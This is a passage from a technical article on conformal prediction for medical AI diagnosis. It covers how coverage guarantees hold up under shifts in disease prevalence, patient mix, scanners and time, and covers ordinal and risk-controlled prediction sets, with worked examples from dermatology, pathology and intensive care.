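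| Cutoff | Benign lesions covered | Melanomas covered | Coverage at 5% melanoma | Coverage at 40% melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (unweighted) | 931 of 950 | 35 of 50 | 96.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.95 (weighted) | 945 of 950 | 47 of 50 | 99.2% | 97.3% |

The correction restores coverage in the referral clinic, but it lowers the probability a diagnosis needs to enter a set from 0.22 to 0.05, so more patients will get both labels.

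The cutoff also becomes less stable, because 50 melanomas now carry 40% of the weight. A standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives an effective sample size of about 280. The 1,000 cases therefore determine the cutoff about as precisely as 280 equally weighted cases would. Reweighting also cannot correct for a disease that is missing from the calibration data.

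### Finding the new prevalence

Calculating the weights requires the share of each diagnosis among the new patients. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking it from past years' patient records. A disease registry can also help, but it usually gives cases per inhabitant rather than the share among patients who will use the system.

A hospital without such records can estimate the shares from the network's predictions on unlabelled patients. Suppose that, in the first clinic, the network's top answer was "melanoma" for 80% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions. In the referral clinic, it is "melanoma" for 38% of all lesions. If π is the unknown share of melanomas, then

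0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.38,

which gives π = 0.40.

With more than two diagnoses, the same reasoning gives one equation per diagnosis. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of old patients with predicted diagnosis i and true diagnosis j. Let μ list how often the network predicts each diagnosis in the new population. The weights w then solve Cw = μ. This solution is unique only if C is invertible, which it isn't if, for example, the network's predictions are unrelated to the true diagnosis.

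Small samples can make the estimate very inaccurate. A random sample of 100 labelled cases from the first clinic would contain about five melanomas. The estimated share of melanomas in the referral clinic would be 31% if the network happened to recognize all five, but 56% if it recognized three.

An error in the estimate affects coverage in the same way as an uncorrected shift. If the sets cover benign lesions 10 points better than melanomas, and the share of melanomas is estimated at 31% when it is really 40%, coverage falls short by about 0.9 points. Overestimates raise coverage, but usually by less than equally large underestimates reduce it, because an underestimate lowers the cutoff and the gap between the diagnoses tends to be wider at lower cutoffs (28 points at 0.78 in the table, 5.5 at 0.95).

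This may be why Li, Han and Ma (2026) found in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* that coverage fell systematically below a 90% target with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, even though the estimated weights were right on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas can prove only that coverage with estimated weights approaches the target as the samples used for estimation grow.

Hospitals can allow for the uncertainty by using a range of weights. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ, then solve the equations using those intervals. Their guarantee is the stricter kind from the second section, which holds for most individual calibration sets. They tested the method on survey data about heart disease, where the share of one label rose from 6% to 36%, and on chest X-rays with six possible findings, one of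 which rose from 4.5% to 44.5%. The method kept its guarantee over 100 repetitions in both tasks, while a version that treated the estimated weights as exact failed to do so on the heart data.

The X-ray test used 67,200 labelled and 35,200 unlabelled images, far more than most hospitals could collect, and its coverage target was only 70%. Li, Han and Ma get narrower ranges for the weights from the same intervals by keeping only combinations that fit all the equations at once. They then use the highest cutoff that any of these combinations gives. If the ranges miss the true weights with probability at most δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ.

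### Separate cutoffs need no prevalence estimate

Class-conditional sets use a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. As the fourth section showed, their coverage of each diagnosis stays at or above 1 − α under pure label shift. Overall coverage is an average of the coverage for each diagnosis, so it also stays at or above 1 − α, whatever the mix of diagnoses.

Using a separate cutoff for each disease often produces larger prediction sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared set sizes in a simulation with three overlapping classes and a 90% target. With about 350 calibration cases and no shift in class frequencies, separate cutoffs gave larger sets than a shared one. After a shift, they gave sets of about the same average size as reweighting with the true weights, because reweighting also had to enlarge the sets. With only about 100 calibration cases, separate cutoffs again gave larger sets. A hospital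 that expects its case mix to change can therefore use separate cutoffs without making its sets much larger than reweighting would, if it has enough calibration cases of each disease.

How far a doctor can trust a "benign" set still depends on how common cancer is, as with the thyroid nodules in the fourth section. Suppose separate cutoffs cover 95% of melanomas, and 60% of benign lesions get a set containing only "benign". If no sets are empty, about 0.4% of patients with a "benign" set in the first clinic have melanoma, compared with 5.3% in the referral clinic.

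### Does each disease look the same in both places?

Reweighting and separate cutoffs both rely on each disease looking the same in the old and new populations. This is doubtful in a referral clinic. General practitioners send on the lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions there look more like melanoma than benign lesions do elsewhere. The melanomas may also be more advanced.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) simulates a disease defined as a measurement above a fixed threshold. Moving the whole population towards higher values makes the disease more common, but it also makes a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) vary by 30%. According to the paper, a test developed in specialist care typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when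 doctors use it for screening in primary care.

Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity would not depend on how common the disease is. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) checked this across 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. The studies may have differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if referral selects for advanced disease and for healthy patients who look as if they might be ill.

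If the same holds for prediction sets, a system calibrated in general practice and then used in a referral clinic would mainly lose coverage of benign lesions. The opposite move is more dangerous because, even with a separate melanoma cutoff, a system calibrated on a referral clinic's advanced melanomas could miss more of the early ones in general practice.

The prevalence estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the network's top answer in the referral clinic is "melanoma" for 90% of the melanomas and 25% of the benign lesions, instead of 80% and 10%. It then predicts melanoma for 51% of all lesions. The earlier equation gives a melanoma share of 59%, but the true share is still 40%. A hospital with past records could compare them with the estimate, and a large disagreement would be a reason to doubt the assumption.

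Li, Han and Ma calibrated on street images from Singapore and tested on images from Boston, which differed in more than prevalence. Coverage stayed below 90% even with the true prevalence weights. Their wider ranges of weights raised coverage above 90%, but only because the extra margin happened to be large enough to offset the other differences, and that margin shrinks as the estimates become more precise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if there is no limit on how the population can change, no method can reliably find the right cutoff for every class without labelled cases from the new population.

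### An evaluation with lung cancer patients

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that predicted whether lung cancer patients would die within two years. In the group used for training, 59.8% of 420 patients died within that time, compared with 28 of 123 (22.8%) in a new group. They repeatedly split the new group into 31 patients for correcting the predicted probabilities, 31 for calibration and 61 for testing, with a 90% coverage target.

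The correction moved all the predicted probabilities up or down together until their average matched the death rate among the first 31 patients. With a model based on clinical data, overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage of the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, and the other 39% got a set containing only "survives", which no patient had received before the correction.

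This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the calibration and test patients came from the same group. If an outcome has prevalence π, overall coverage of 1 − α guarantees only that coverage for that outcome is at least 1 − α/π, which is 56% here. Correcting for prevalence can make sets shorter and more useful for most patients, but it can also make them omit the outcome that matters most.

The researchers also tried Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. With a second model, based on features of the scans, 84.5% of the patients who died got a set containing only "survives". Those misses alone lower overall coverage to about 81%, well below the target. This probably happened because the two groups differed in more than their death rates, though badly estimated weights could have had the same effect.

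With separate cutoffs for the two outcomes, the clinical model gave a "survives" set to only 1.7% of the patients who died, but also to only 4.4% of all patients. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the low overall share to having too few deaths for calibration. A 90% target requires at least nine, and 77% of random samples of 31 patients contain fewer. But when they calibrated on 61 patients, which almost always included enough deaths, only about 15% of patients got a "survives" set. The model itself was probably the larger obstacle. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died only 69% of the time.

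## Does the guarantee survive a new hospital, scanner or year?

The coverage guarantee doesn't automatically hold at a new hospital, on a new scanner or in a later year. Laboratories stain tissue differently, scanners reproduce colours differently, and hospitals treat different kinds of patients. These differences can raise the scores of correct diagnoses, which makes a cutoff computed from the old cases too low.

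Mehrtens and colleagues tested this with CAMELYON17, a dataset that includes 50 microscope slides with marked tumour regions from five centres. They trained and calibrated their tumour detectors on small image patches from centres 1, 3 and 5. Coverage held on other patches from those centres but fell short on patches from centres 2 and 4. Recomputing the cutoff from 1,000 patches from centres 2 and 4 restored coverage there without retraining.

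### Recalibrating on local cases

Local recalibration requires labelled cases from every new site, which Mehrtens and colleagues think could be a very large burden. If a pathologist took two minutes per image, 1,000 labels would take about 33 hours, and the hospital might have to repeat the work after buying a new scanner. Separate cutoffs for each diagnosis or patient group would require more cases.

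The experiment probably makes recalibration look easier than it is. If the 50 slides are spread evenly over the five clinics, the 1,000 new calibration patches came from about 20 slides, and the test patches probably came from the same slides. A hospital needs coverage for patients whose slides it hasn't seen, so it should calibrate on many patients instead of many patches from a few. As the second section showed, 200 independent cases can be enough if the hospital targets 90% coverage and can accept 85%.

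A new cutoff doesn't make the network more accurate. If the network makes more mistakes at the new hospital, recalibration restores coverage by making the sets larger.

The breast and lung cancer study by Hu and colleagues supports local calibration. Other developers had trained its image networks on other data, and average coverage was 90 to 93% on all four tasks at a 90% target. But the calibration and test patients came from the same cohort, so the study doesn't show that a cutoff set at one hospital would work at another.

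### When only the mix of patients changes

A new hospital may not need new labels if it differs from the old one only in its mix of patients. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, the distribution of features changes, but patients with the same features have the same chance of each diagnosis as before. In symbols, q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x), where p refers to the old hospital and q to the new one.

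Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that this strategy is the same as for a changed prevalence, except that the weight depends on the patient's features instead of the diagnosis. The cutoff is again the score at which the running total of the weights reaches a fraction 1 − α of their sum, which includes the new patient's weight.

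In an invented example, 20% of the old hospital's patients and 60% of the new hospital's are over 65. The sets cover 93% of younger patients and 78% of older ones. Coverage is therefore 90% at the old hospital but only 84% at the new one. Weighting corrects this by giving each older calibration patient a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. With 1,000 calibration cases, the formula from the previous section gives an effective sample size of 500.

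A photograph or a set of blood tests has too many possible values for anyone to count how common each is. Tibshirani and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell the two sites apart, using unlabelled patients from both. If it gives a patient a probability p̂ of coming from the new site, the estimated weight is

p̂ / (1 − p̂).

These odds equal q(x)/p(x) times a constant that depends on how many patients each site contributed. The constant cancels when each weight is divided by the total. In the example, with equal numbers from both hospitals, a good classifier would give an older patient a probability of 0.75, so the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, as before.

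They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features and a 90% coverage target. They created the shift artificially by drawing some kinds of test cases more often than others. Over 5,000 repetitions, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without a shift. To check whether a smaller effective sample size explained this, they ran the ordinary method on a calibration set cut down to that size and found almost the same variation.

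### When two sites have little in common

Weighting works only if every kind of patient at the new site could also have appeared at the old one. Suppose a new scanner gives every image a faint blue tint that no earlier image had. A classifier can then separate the two sites perfectly, so the calibration cases get weights near zero and the new patient gets an enormous one. The calibration cases never reach the required share of the total weight, so every prediction set contains every diagnosis. This happens even if the tint has no effect on the diagnosis.

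The same problem affects individual patients when the sites overlap only partly. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the target is 90%, any patient with a weight above 111 gets the full list. In the aircraft study, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a case came from the new site, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

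Comparing fewer features can make the weights easier to calculate. If patients of each sex are alike at both hospitals and only the proportions of men and women differ, the weight for each sex is its proportion at the new hospital divided by its proportion at the original one. The new hospital then has to share only those overall proportions, not each patient's sex. But this requires knowing that no other difference between the hospitals matters.

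Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested weighting on real hospital records of US intensive care patients from 2014 and 2015. They turned 20 clinical variables into 306 features per patient. For every pair of hospitals, they trained and calibrated a model at one and used it at the other, with a 90% coverage target. The three tasks were to predict whether a patient would die, which of eight conditions they had, and how many more days they would stay in intensive care.

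| Task | Hospitals | Pairs below 90% coverage: ordinary / weighted | Average size of set or interval: ordinary / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 16 | 63% / 5% | 1.31 / 1.64 labels |
| Eight conditions | 7 | 78% / 27% | 4.85 / 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 15 | 60% / 10% | 7.9 / 34.0 days |

The share of pairs below 90% is a poor measure of how serious the shortfall was, because about half of the pairs could fall just below the target by chance even without a shift. But some shortfalls were clearly not due to chance. For death and length of stay, coverage with the ordinary method was up to 30 percentage points too low, and weighting brought it back to the target in those cases.

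Achieving this required much larger sets. If no set was empty, at least 64% of patients in the death task got both "dies" and "survives", compared with 31% before weighting. An interval 34 days wide is useless for planning when most intensive care stays in the database lasted one to three days.

The cause is probably a lack of overlap between the hospitals' patient populations. Given one patient from each of two hospitals, a classifier could tell which came from which about 94% of the time on average. So many patients at the new hospital must have had very large weights, which lead to very long lists.

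Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals, because weighting usually restored coverage. This doesn't follow, since very large sets would raise coverage whatever the difference was. Still, large sets are safer than small ones that miss the outcome too often, and they would give the new hospital a reason not to rely on the model until it has labelled some of its own patients.

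### Unfamiliar scanners and tissue

A hospital can also look for signs that new cases differ from the old ones. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, did this for prostate biopsies. They trained and calibrated their system on 7,788 biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm, with separate cutoffs for "benign" and "cancer". On 794 further biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system made one error at a 99.9% target, compared with 14 without prediction sets, and gave 22% of the biopsies both labels.

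The 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases per class, but the researchers had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With the usual formula, every biopsy would have received both labels. They seem to have used a formula with n instead of n+1, which makes the largest calibration score the cutoff. That guarantees average coverage of about 99.7% for cancer and 99.8% for benign tissue. It therefore allows two to three times as many misses as the stated target.

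To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers scanned 449 slides on two machines and retrained the system on images from only one. The error rate stayed within its limit on new slides scanned on that machine, but exceeded the limit at every coverage target when the same slides were scanned on the other. The error rates also differed from their intended levels on slides from two hospitals with different laboratories and scanners, Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden and Stavanger University Hospital in Norway.

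Olsson and colleagues then tested how many new slides it would take to detect the change. They compared the system's predictions on new slides with those on the calibration slides, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, 10 for the Karolinska slides and 12 for the Stavanger slides.

These numbers are encouragingly small, although case mix may explain part of the difference at the two hospitals. Benign slides made up 33% of the Karolinska set and 71% of the Stavanger set, compared with 56% of the calibration set. A hospital that ran the test weekly at the study's 5% level would also get two or three false alarms a year on average. After a true alarm, it would still have to recalibrate.

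The researchers also tested the system on 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as rare cancers and harmless changes that resemble cancer. It gave both labels to 80% of them and made three errors, compared with 44 without prediction sets. This caution was justified, but the system helped little with the harmless changes. None of those 108 biopsies received "benign" as its only label, and the one biopsy in the whole group that did was a cancer.

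The system included both labels here because the network happened to assign neither one a high probability. But a network can assign one label a high probability even for an image unlike any in its training data, and the prediction set may then be small and leave out the correct label.

In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) deal with this by screening slides before making prediction sets. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma. It uses a modified network whose output reflects how far a slide is from the training slides, and it removes uninformative parts of each slide. With a 95% target, the version built on an ordinary image network gave both labels to about 15 patients and reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than four.

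The researchers then mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, mostly of the bladder, which can look similar under a microscope. Without screening, coverage fell to 47.8%. Neither label is right for the added patients, so covering 95% of the lung patients gives 47.5% overall. A new cutoff could not have helped, because even a set with both labels omits the added patients' correct diagnosis.

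Screening can solve this problem, but it also rejects many patients the model is meant for. TRUECAM scores each slide by how uncertain the network is about the slide's parts, and rejects slides with high scores. When it rejected 99% of the patients with other cancers, it also rejected 39% of the lung patients. If 100 patients of each kind arrived, it would accept 61 lung patients and one other. The prediction sets would then have to contain the correct diagnosis for 96.6% of the accepted lung patients to reach 95% coverage overall.

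TRUECAM makes this kind of allowance by enlarging the prediction sets according to the expected number of undetected outsiders. In tests with different proportions of other cancers, coverage stayed close to 95%, but more patients got both labels. Screening worked better with either of two foundation models, UNI or CONCH, than with the ordinary image network. Given one lung patient and one outsider, UNI's scores ranked the outsider as less familiar about 97% of the time and CONCH's about 98%, compared with 95% for the ordinary network.

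Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slides of a new kind could pass a threshold tuned on these four other cancers. A pathologist still has to read any rejected slide, because the patient needs a diagnosis.

### How much coverage can a change cost?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss that holds for any change. Let R be the list of scores of the n calibration cases followed by the new patient's score, and let Rⁱ be the list after calibration case i and the new patient trade places. Each calibration case gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Then

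coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the limit for the ordinary method.

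*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that when all the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new patient from another, coverage falls below the target by at most the total variation distance between the two hospitals' data distributions. If that distance is 0.03, a 90% target still guarantees at least 87% coverage.

The distance can be measured between the scores alone, which makes the result more useful. In the earlier example, the blue tint makes the two sets of images completely different, so the distance between them is 1. But if the network ignores the tint, the scores of correct diagnoses have the same distribution as before and no coverage is lost. Reweighting by image features would have produced lists containing every possible diagnosis here.

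*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the scores, which generally gives a tighter limit. This works because coverage depends only on how many scores lie at or below the cutoff.

A hospital can rarely calculate these limits before it starts using a system, because the score of the correct diagnosis is unknown until someone confirms the diagnosis. A hospital with enough confirmed cases could recalibrate instead. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the distributions, and offers ways to estimate the loss of coverage using unlabelled data. The limits also don't show whether coverage will rise or fall, and it may rise if the new patients are easier to diagnose.

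### Changes over time

Barber and colleagues' formula is most useful when patients or equipment change gradually, because the hospital can then give recent cases more weight. For example, it can give the latest case a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. With ρ = 0.99, a case from 100 patients ago has a weight of 0.37 and one from 500 patients ago has a weight of less than 0.01.

If each new patient's score distribution differs from the previous patient's by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001, the proven limit on the loss of coverage is about 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases. The limit falls to about 2 points if the weights shrink by 1% with each older case (ρ = 0.99). But the effective sample size then never exceeds about 200, however many cases the hospital collects. If the patients haven't changed at all, average coverage still meets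 the target, because the weights don't depend on the patients' features or diagnoses.

Barber and colleagues tested their weighted method on electricity use in Australia. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while the ordinary method's coverage fell far below it for a long stretch.

Online methods react to the misses themselves. Barber and colleagues describe one that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, which changes the error rate used for the next prediction according to the coverage so far. In its simplest form, the rule is

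new αₜ = old αₜ + γ · (α − m),

where m is 1 if the last set missed the diagnosis and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which raises the cutoff and lengthens the next patient's list. A covered diagnosis raises αₜ by 0.001. Nine covered patients therefore cancel out one miss, which is the intended ratio.

This rule limits the number of misses without any assumption about the patients. Once αₜ reaches 0 or below, the next set contains every possible diagnosis and cannot miss, so αₜ never falls below −0.009. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the number of misses is always less than 10% of the patients seen so far plus 11. Among the first 1,000 patients, for example, there are at most 110 misses, even if the hospital changes its scanner halfway through.

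However, the limit applies only to the running count. A method could meet it by giving 90% of patients the full list and the rest an empty one. After a sudden change, ten patients in a row could also be missed before αₜ fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

In medicine, the main difficulty is that the rule needs the correct diagnosis before the next patient arrives. If a clinic sees 50 patients a day and biopsy results take ten working days, the first miss after a change can't affect the cutoff until the clinic has seen about 500 more patients. For a model that predicts two-year survival, the delay would be up to two years.

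Many diagnoses are never confirmed, and this can cause an online method to move the cutoff in the wrong direction. Suppose the prediction sets miss the diagnosis of 100 of 1,000 patients, as intended with a 90% target. Doctors biopsy 300 patients, mostly those whose sets include melanoma, and only 15 of the misses are among them. Most of the other 85 are patients whose sets gave the doctor no reason to order a biopsy. An online method that uses only biopsy results calculates a miss rate of 5%, so it makes the sets smaller and the true miss rate rises above 10%.

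The clinic could correct for this by checking a random sample of the other 700 patients, through a second expert reading or a follow-up visit. If it checked 200 of them, each would count as 3.5 patients in the estimated miss rate. An expert reading is less certain than a biopsy. Follow-up takes months, so a cutoff that depended on it would still lag behind a sudden change.

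## Can the guarantee reflect how serious a mistake is?

Coverage counts every missed diagnosis equally. A set that omits a melanoma adds as much to the error rate as one that omits a harmless keratosis. On a severity scale, a set listing only "none" for a patient with severe disease counts the same as one listing only "moderate". Statisticians can rule out sets that make no medical sense, or replace the coverage guarantee with one about average harm.

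### Severity grades

Many diagnoses are grades on a scale, and a set of grades should have no gaps. "Grade 2 or 3" is more useful than "grade 1 or 4", which isn't a useful answer because a doctor who can't rule out either end of the scale can hardly rule out the middle. LAC can leave such gaps. If the network gives grades 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30, and the threshold for inclusion is 0.22, the set is {2, 4}.

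Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, avoided this by growing each set outwards from the most likely grade. In the example, the set starts with grade 2. The more likely of its two neighbours, grade 3, is added next and brings the total probability to 0.60. Grade 4 is also more likely than grade 1, and adding it brings the total to 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.80, the set is {2, 3, 4}. The cutoff comes from the calibration cases, so the ordinary coverage guarantee holds.

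The method was tested on a network that grades spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, as none, mild, moderate or severe. MRI scans of 409 patients provided 6,093 gradings, because each scan shows several discs. At a 90% target, coverage was 90.1% and the average set held 1.28 grades. LAC did equally well and almost always gave the same sets, since an accurate network with only four grades rarely assigns high probability to two distant grades and low probability to those between them.

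Coverage was lower for mild and moderate stenosis than for the two ends of the scale. It also fell from 98.6% at the highest disc, where stenosis is rare, to 83.2% at the disc with the worst average severity. Sets without gaps can therefore still have uneven coverage.

Large prediction sets did work as a warning. Among the 70 patients with the largest average sets, 17 had something on the scan that could mislead the network, such as metal implants, motion blur or a tumour, compared with only 5 in a random sample of 70.

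A second early study, *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* by Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022), used plain LAC on four grades of breast density. At a 95% target, discarding every set that contained all four grades raised the agreement between the network and radiologists from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.72. But this discarded 56% of the predictions, and coverage of the rest was about 7 points below the target. The lower coverage is expected because a set with all four grades always contains the correct one, so all the misses were among the remaining 44%.

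Newer work looks at how far a miss falls from the set. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, use a score from weather forecasting. Let F(k) be the probability of grade k or lower, and K the number of grades. The score of a candidate grade y is

(1/(K−1)) · Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})²,

with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1. Moving from grade k to grade k + 1 changes the score by (2F(k) − 1)/(K − 1). This is negative until F(k) reaches one half and positive afterwards, so the scores fall towards the median grade and rise beyond it. Any cutoff then selects an unbroken run of grades.

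One of their examples has five grades with probabilities 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35. Growing a set step by step from grade 3 gives {1, 2, 3}, because reaching grade 5 would require adding the unlikely grade 4 first. The new score gives {3, 4, 5}. On average, the true grade lies 0.74 grades outside the first set and 0.30 outside the second. The second set also has a higher total probability (0.79 compared with 0.61), so an exact search for the shortest range would have found it too.

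On images of breast tissue and retinas, when the set missed the true grade, that grade tended to be closer to the set with the new score than with older ordinal methods, although the new score's sets were not always the smallest. A miss by one grade still counts the same as a miss by three under the guarantee.

### A limit on average harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) changes the guarantee by replacing "missed or not" with a loss, a number that measures how bad the result is for a patient. The user chooses the loss and a limit α on its average. A setting λ controls the size of the sets. The loss must never rise as λ grows, and it must never exceed some maximum B.

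Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over n calibration cases. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss for a new patient is then at most α. To see why, suppose we knew the new patient's loss at every λ and chose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 patients is at most α. Because the patients are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the new patient's expected loss would also be at most α. In practice we know only that the new patient's loss is at most B, so we use B in its place. This can only raise the chosen λ, and raising λ never increases the loss.

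If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With the 19 photographs from the first section and α = 0.1, the number of misses plus one must be at most 2. That allows one miss, so the cutoff is again the 18th smallest score.

The maximum loss, B, matters a great deal in small samples. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, multiplying the inequality by 200 shows that the calibration losses plus B can total at most 10. If B = 1, the losses can total 9, an average of 4.5%. If B = 10, they must total zero. For a larger B, no λ satisfies the inequality, so the method returns the largest possible sets. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the general minimum sample size as n ≥ B/α − 1.

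### Weighting a missed cancer

Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, a missed benign lesion a loss of 1 and a covered diagnosis a loss of 0. The invented skin clinic from the sixth section had 950 benign lesions and 50 melanomas in its calibration set. At its cutoff of 0.78, the sets missed 19 benign lesions and 15 melanomas, for a total loss of 169. Adding B = 10 and dividing by 1,001 gives 0.179, far above a limit of 0.05. At a cutoff of 0.95, the sets missed five benign lesions and three melanomas, and the same calculation gives 0.045, which is within the limit.

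The weights here raise one cutoff for all diagnoses, so "nevus" enters more sets along with "melanoma". A clinic that wants only the dangerous diagnosis to enter more sets can multiply each probability by its weight before comparing it with the cutoff. Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof still applies, because it holds for any sets that grow with λ.

A limit on average loss can allow many missed cancers when cancer is rare, even if each missed cancer has a heavy weight. If cancers make up a share π of patients and a missed cancer has a loss of w, the sets can miss up to α/(wπ) of the cancers and still meet the guarantee. With w = 10 and α = 0.05, this is 10% when 5% of patients have cancer but 50% when 1% do. A separate cutoff for cancer can limit the share missed directly, if there are enough cancer cases to calibrate it. Heavy weights also don't reduce the number of calibration cases needed.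 Dividing both the weights and the limit by 10 leaves the guarantee unchanged, so a weight of 10 with a limit of 0.05 needs as many calibration cases as a coverage target of 99.5%.

For severity grades, the loss could be the number of grades between the recorded grade and the nearest grade in the set. With four grades, the largest possible loss, B, is 3. A hospital could require an average loss of at most 0.1 grades.

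### How much of a tumour does the outline miss?

Risk control is especially useful for segmentation, in which a network marks the part of an image that shows a tumour. The prediction set is now a set of pixels, and the loss is the share of the tumour's pixels that it leaves out:

1 − |Y ∩ C(X)| / |Y|,

where Y is the set of true tumour pixels. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the steps. The method marks every pixel whose tumour probability reaches a threshold, computes the missed share in each calibration image, and uses the inequality above to set the threshold.

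Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 images for calibration, 781 for testing and a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.9%. However, the limit applies to the average over images, so a system could meet it by outlining nine polyps perfectly and missing the tenth entirely, which is far worse than missing the edges of all ten.

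A hospital can always miss less of a tumour by marking more healthy tissue, so the usefulness of the outlines depends on how much healthy tissue they mark by mistake. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) retrains the network to account for the later calibration step. This lowered the share of healthy pixels marked as tumour by 23 to 42% on average, while the share of tumour missed stayed at its limit.

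The basic method can't directly limit the share of marked pixels that are healthy, because marking more pixels may raise or lower that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses (measures of error) that can move in either direction like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses and finds that this one behaves smoothly enough on the polyp images for the method to work in practice.

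Ordinary pixel coverage is a much weaker guarantee, because sets can miss a small tumour entirely and still cover nearly all the pixels. Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, built APS sets for individual pixels in chest scans to check outlines of the heart and lungs before radiotherapy. In 29% of the slices that showed both lungs, their network drew a heart where the reference had none. These false outlines shrank faster than real ones as the coverage target rose. A cutoff on the speed of shrinking would have removed 136 of 237 false hearts, along with 94 of 944 real ones. The pixel sets helped to find suspicious outlines, but they did not limit how much of an organ the network missed.

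### Lists of related diagnoses

A list is easier to act on if its diagnoses call for similar treatment. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) keep the coverage guarantee but look for sets that have a low loss, as defined by the user. StratCP, which the next section describes, also puts its sets in a clinical order.

In the simplest case, listing each diagnosis carries its own burden, such as the price and discomfort of the test for it. If the network's probabilities are right, the least burdensome sets contain every diagnosis whose probability divided by its burden is above a cutoff. Because this burden doesn't include the harm of missing a diagnosis, a dangerous disease with an expensive test would need a higher probability to get onto the list, which a hospital may not want.

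Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested their method on photographs of 114 skin conditions, defining a set's penalty as the number of disease categories it included. The categories came from an expert taxonomy of skin diseases, so conditions in the same category may not share a treatment. In one example, for a patient with squamous cell carcinoma, the standard set listed nine conditions, some benign and some malignant, while their method's set listed five related malignant conditions.

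One of the two methods tried, a penalty method, works like RAPS but penalizes each new category instead of each extra diagnosis. The other, a greedy method, builds the list one diagnosis at a time, favoring likely diagnoses that add few new categories. The target was 90% coverage.

| Conditions | Method | Categories per set | Conditions per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 114 | Standard | 6.1 | 41.8 |
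| | Penalty | 5.6 | 34.7 |
| | Greedy | 2.9 | 64.2 |
| 49 easier ones | Standard | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| | Penalty | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| | Greedy | 3.1 | 29.4 |

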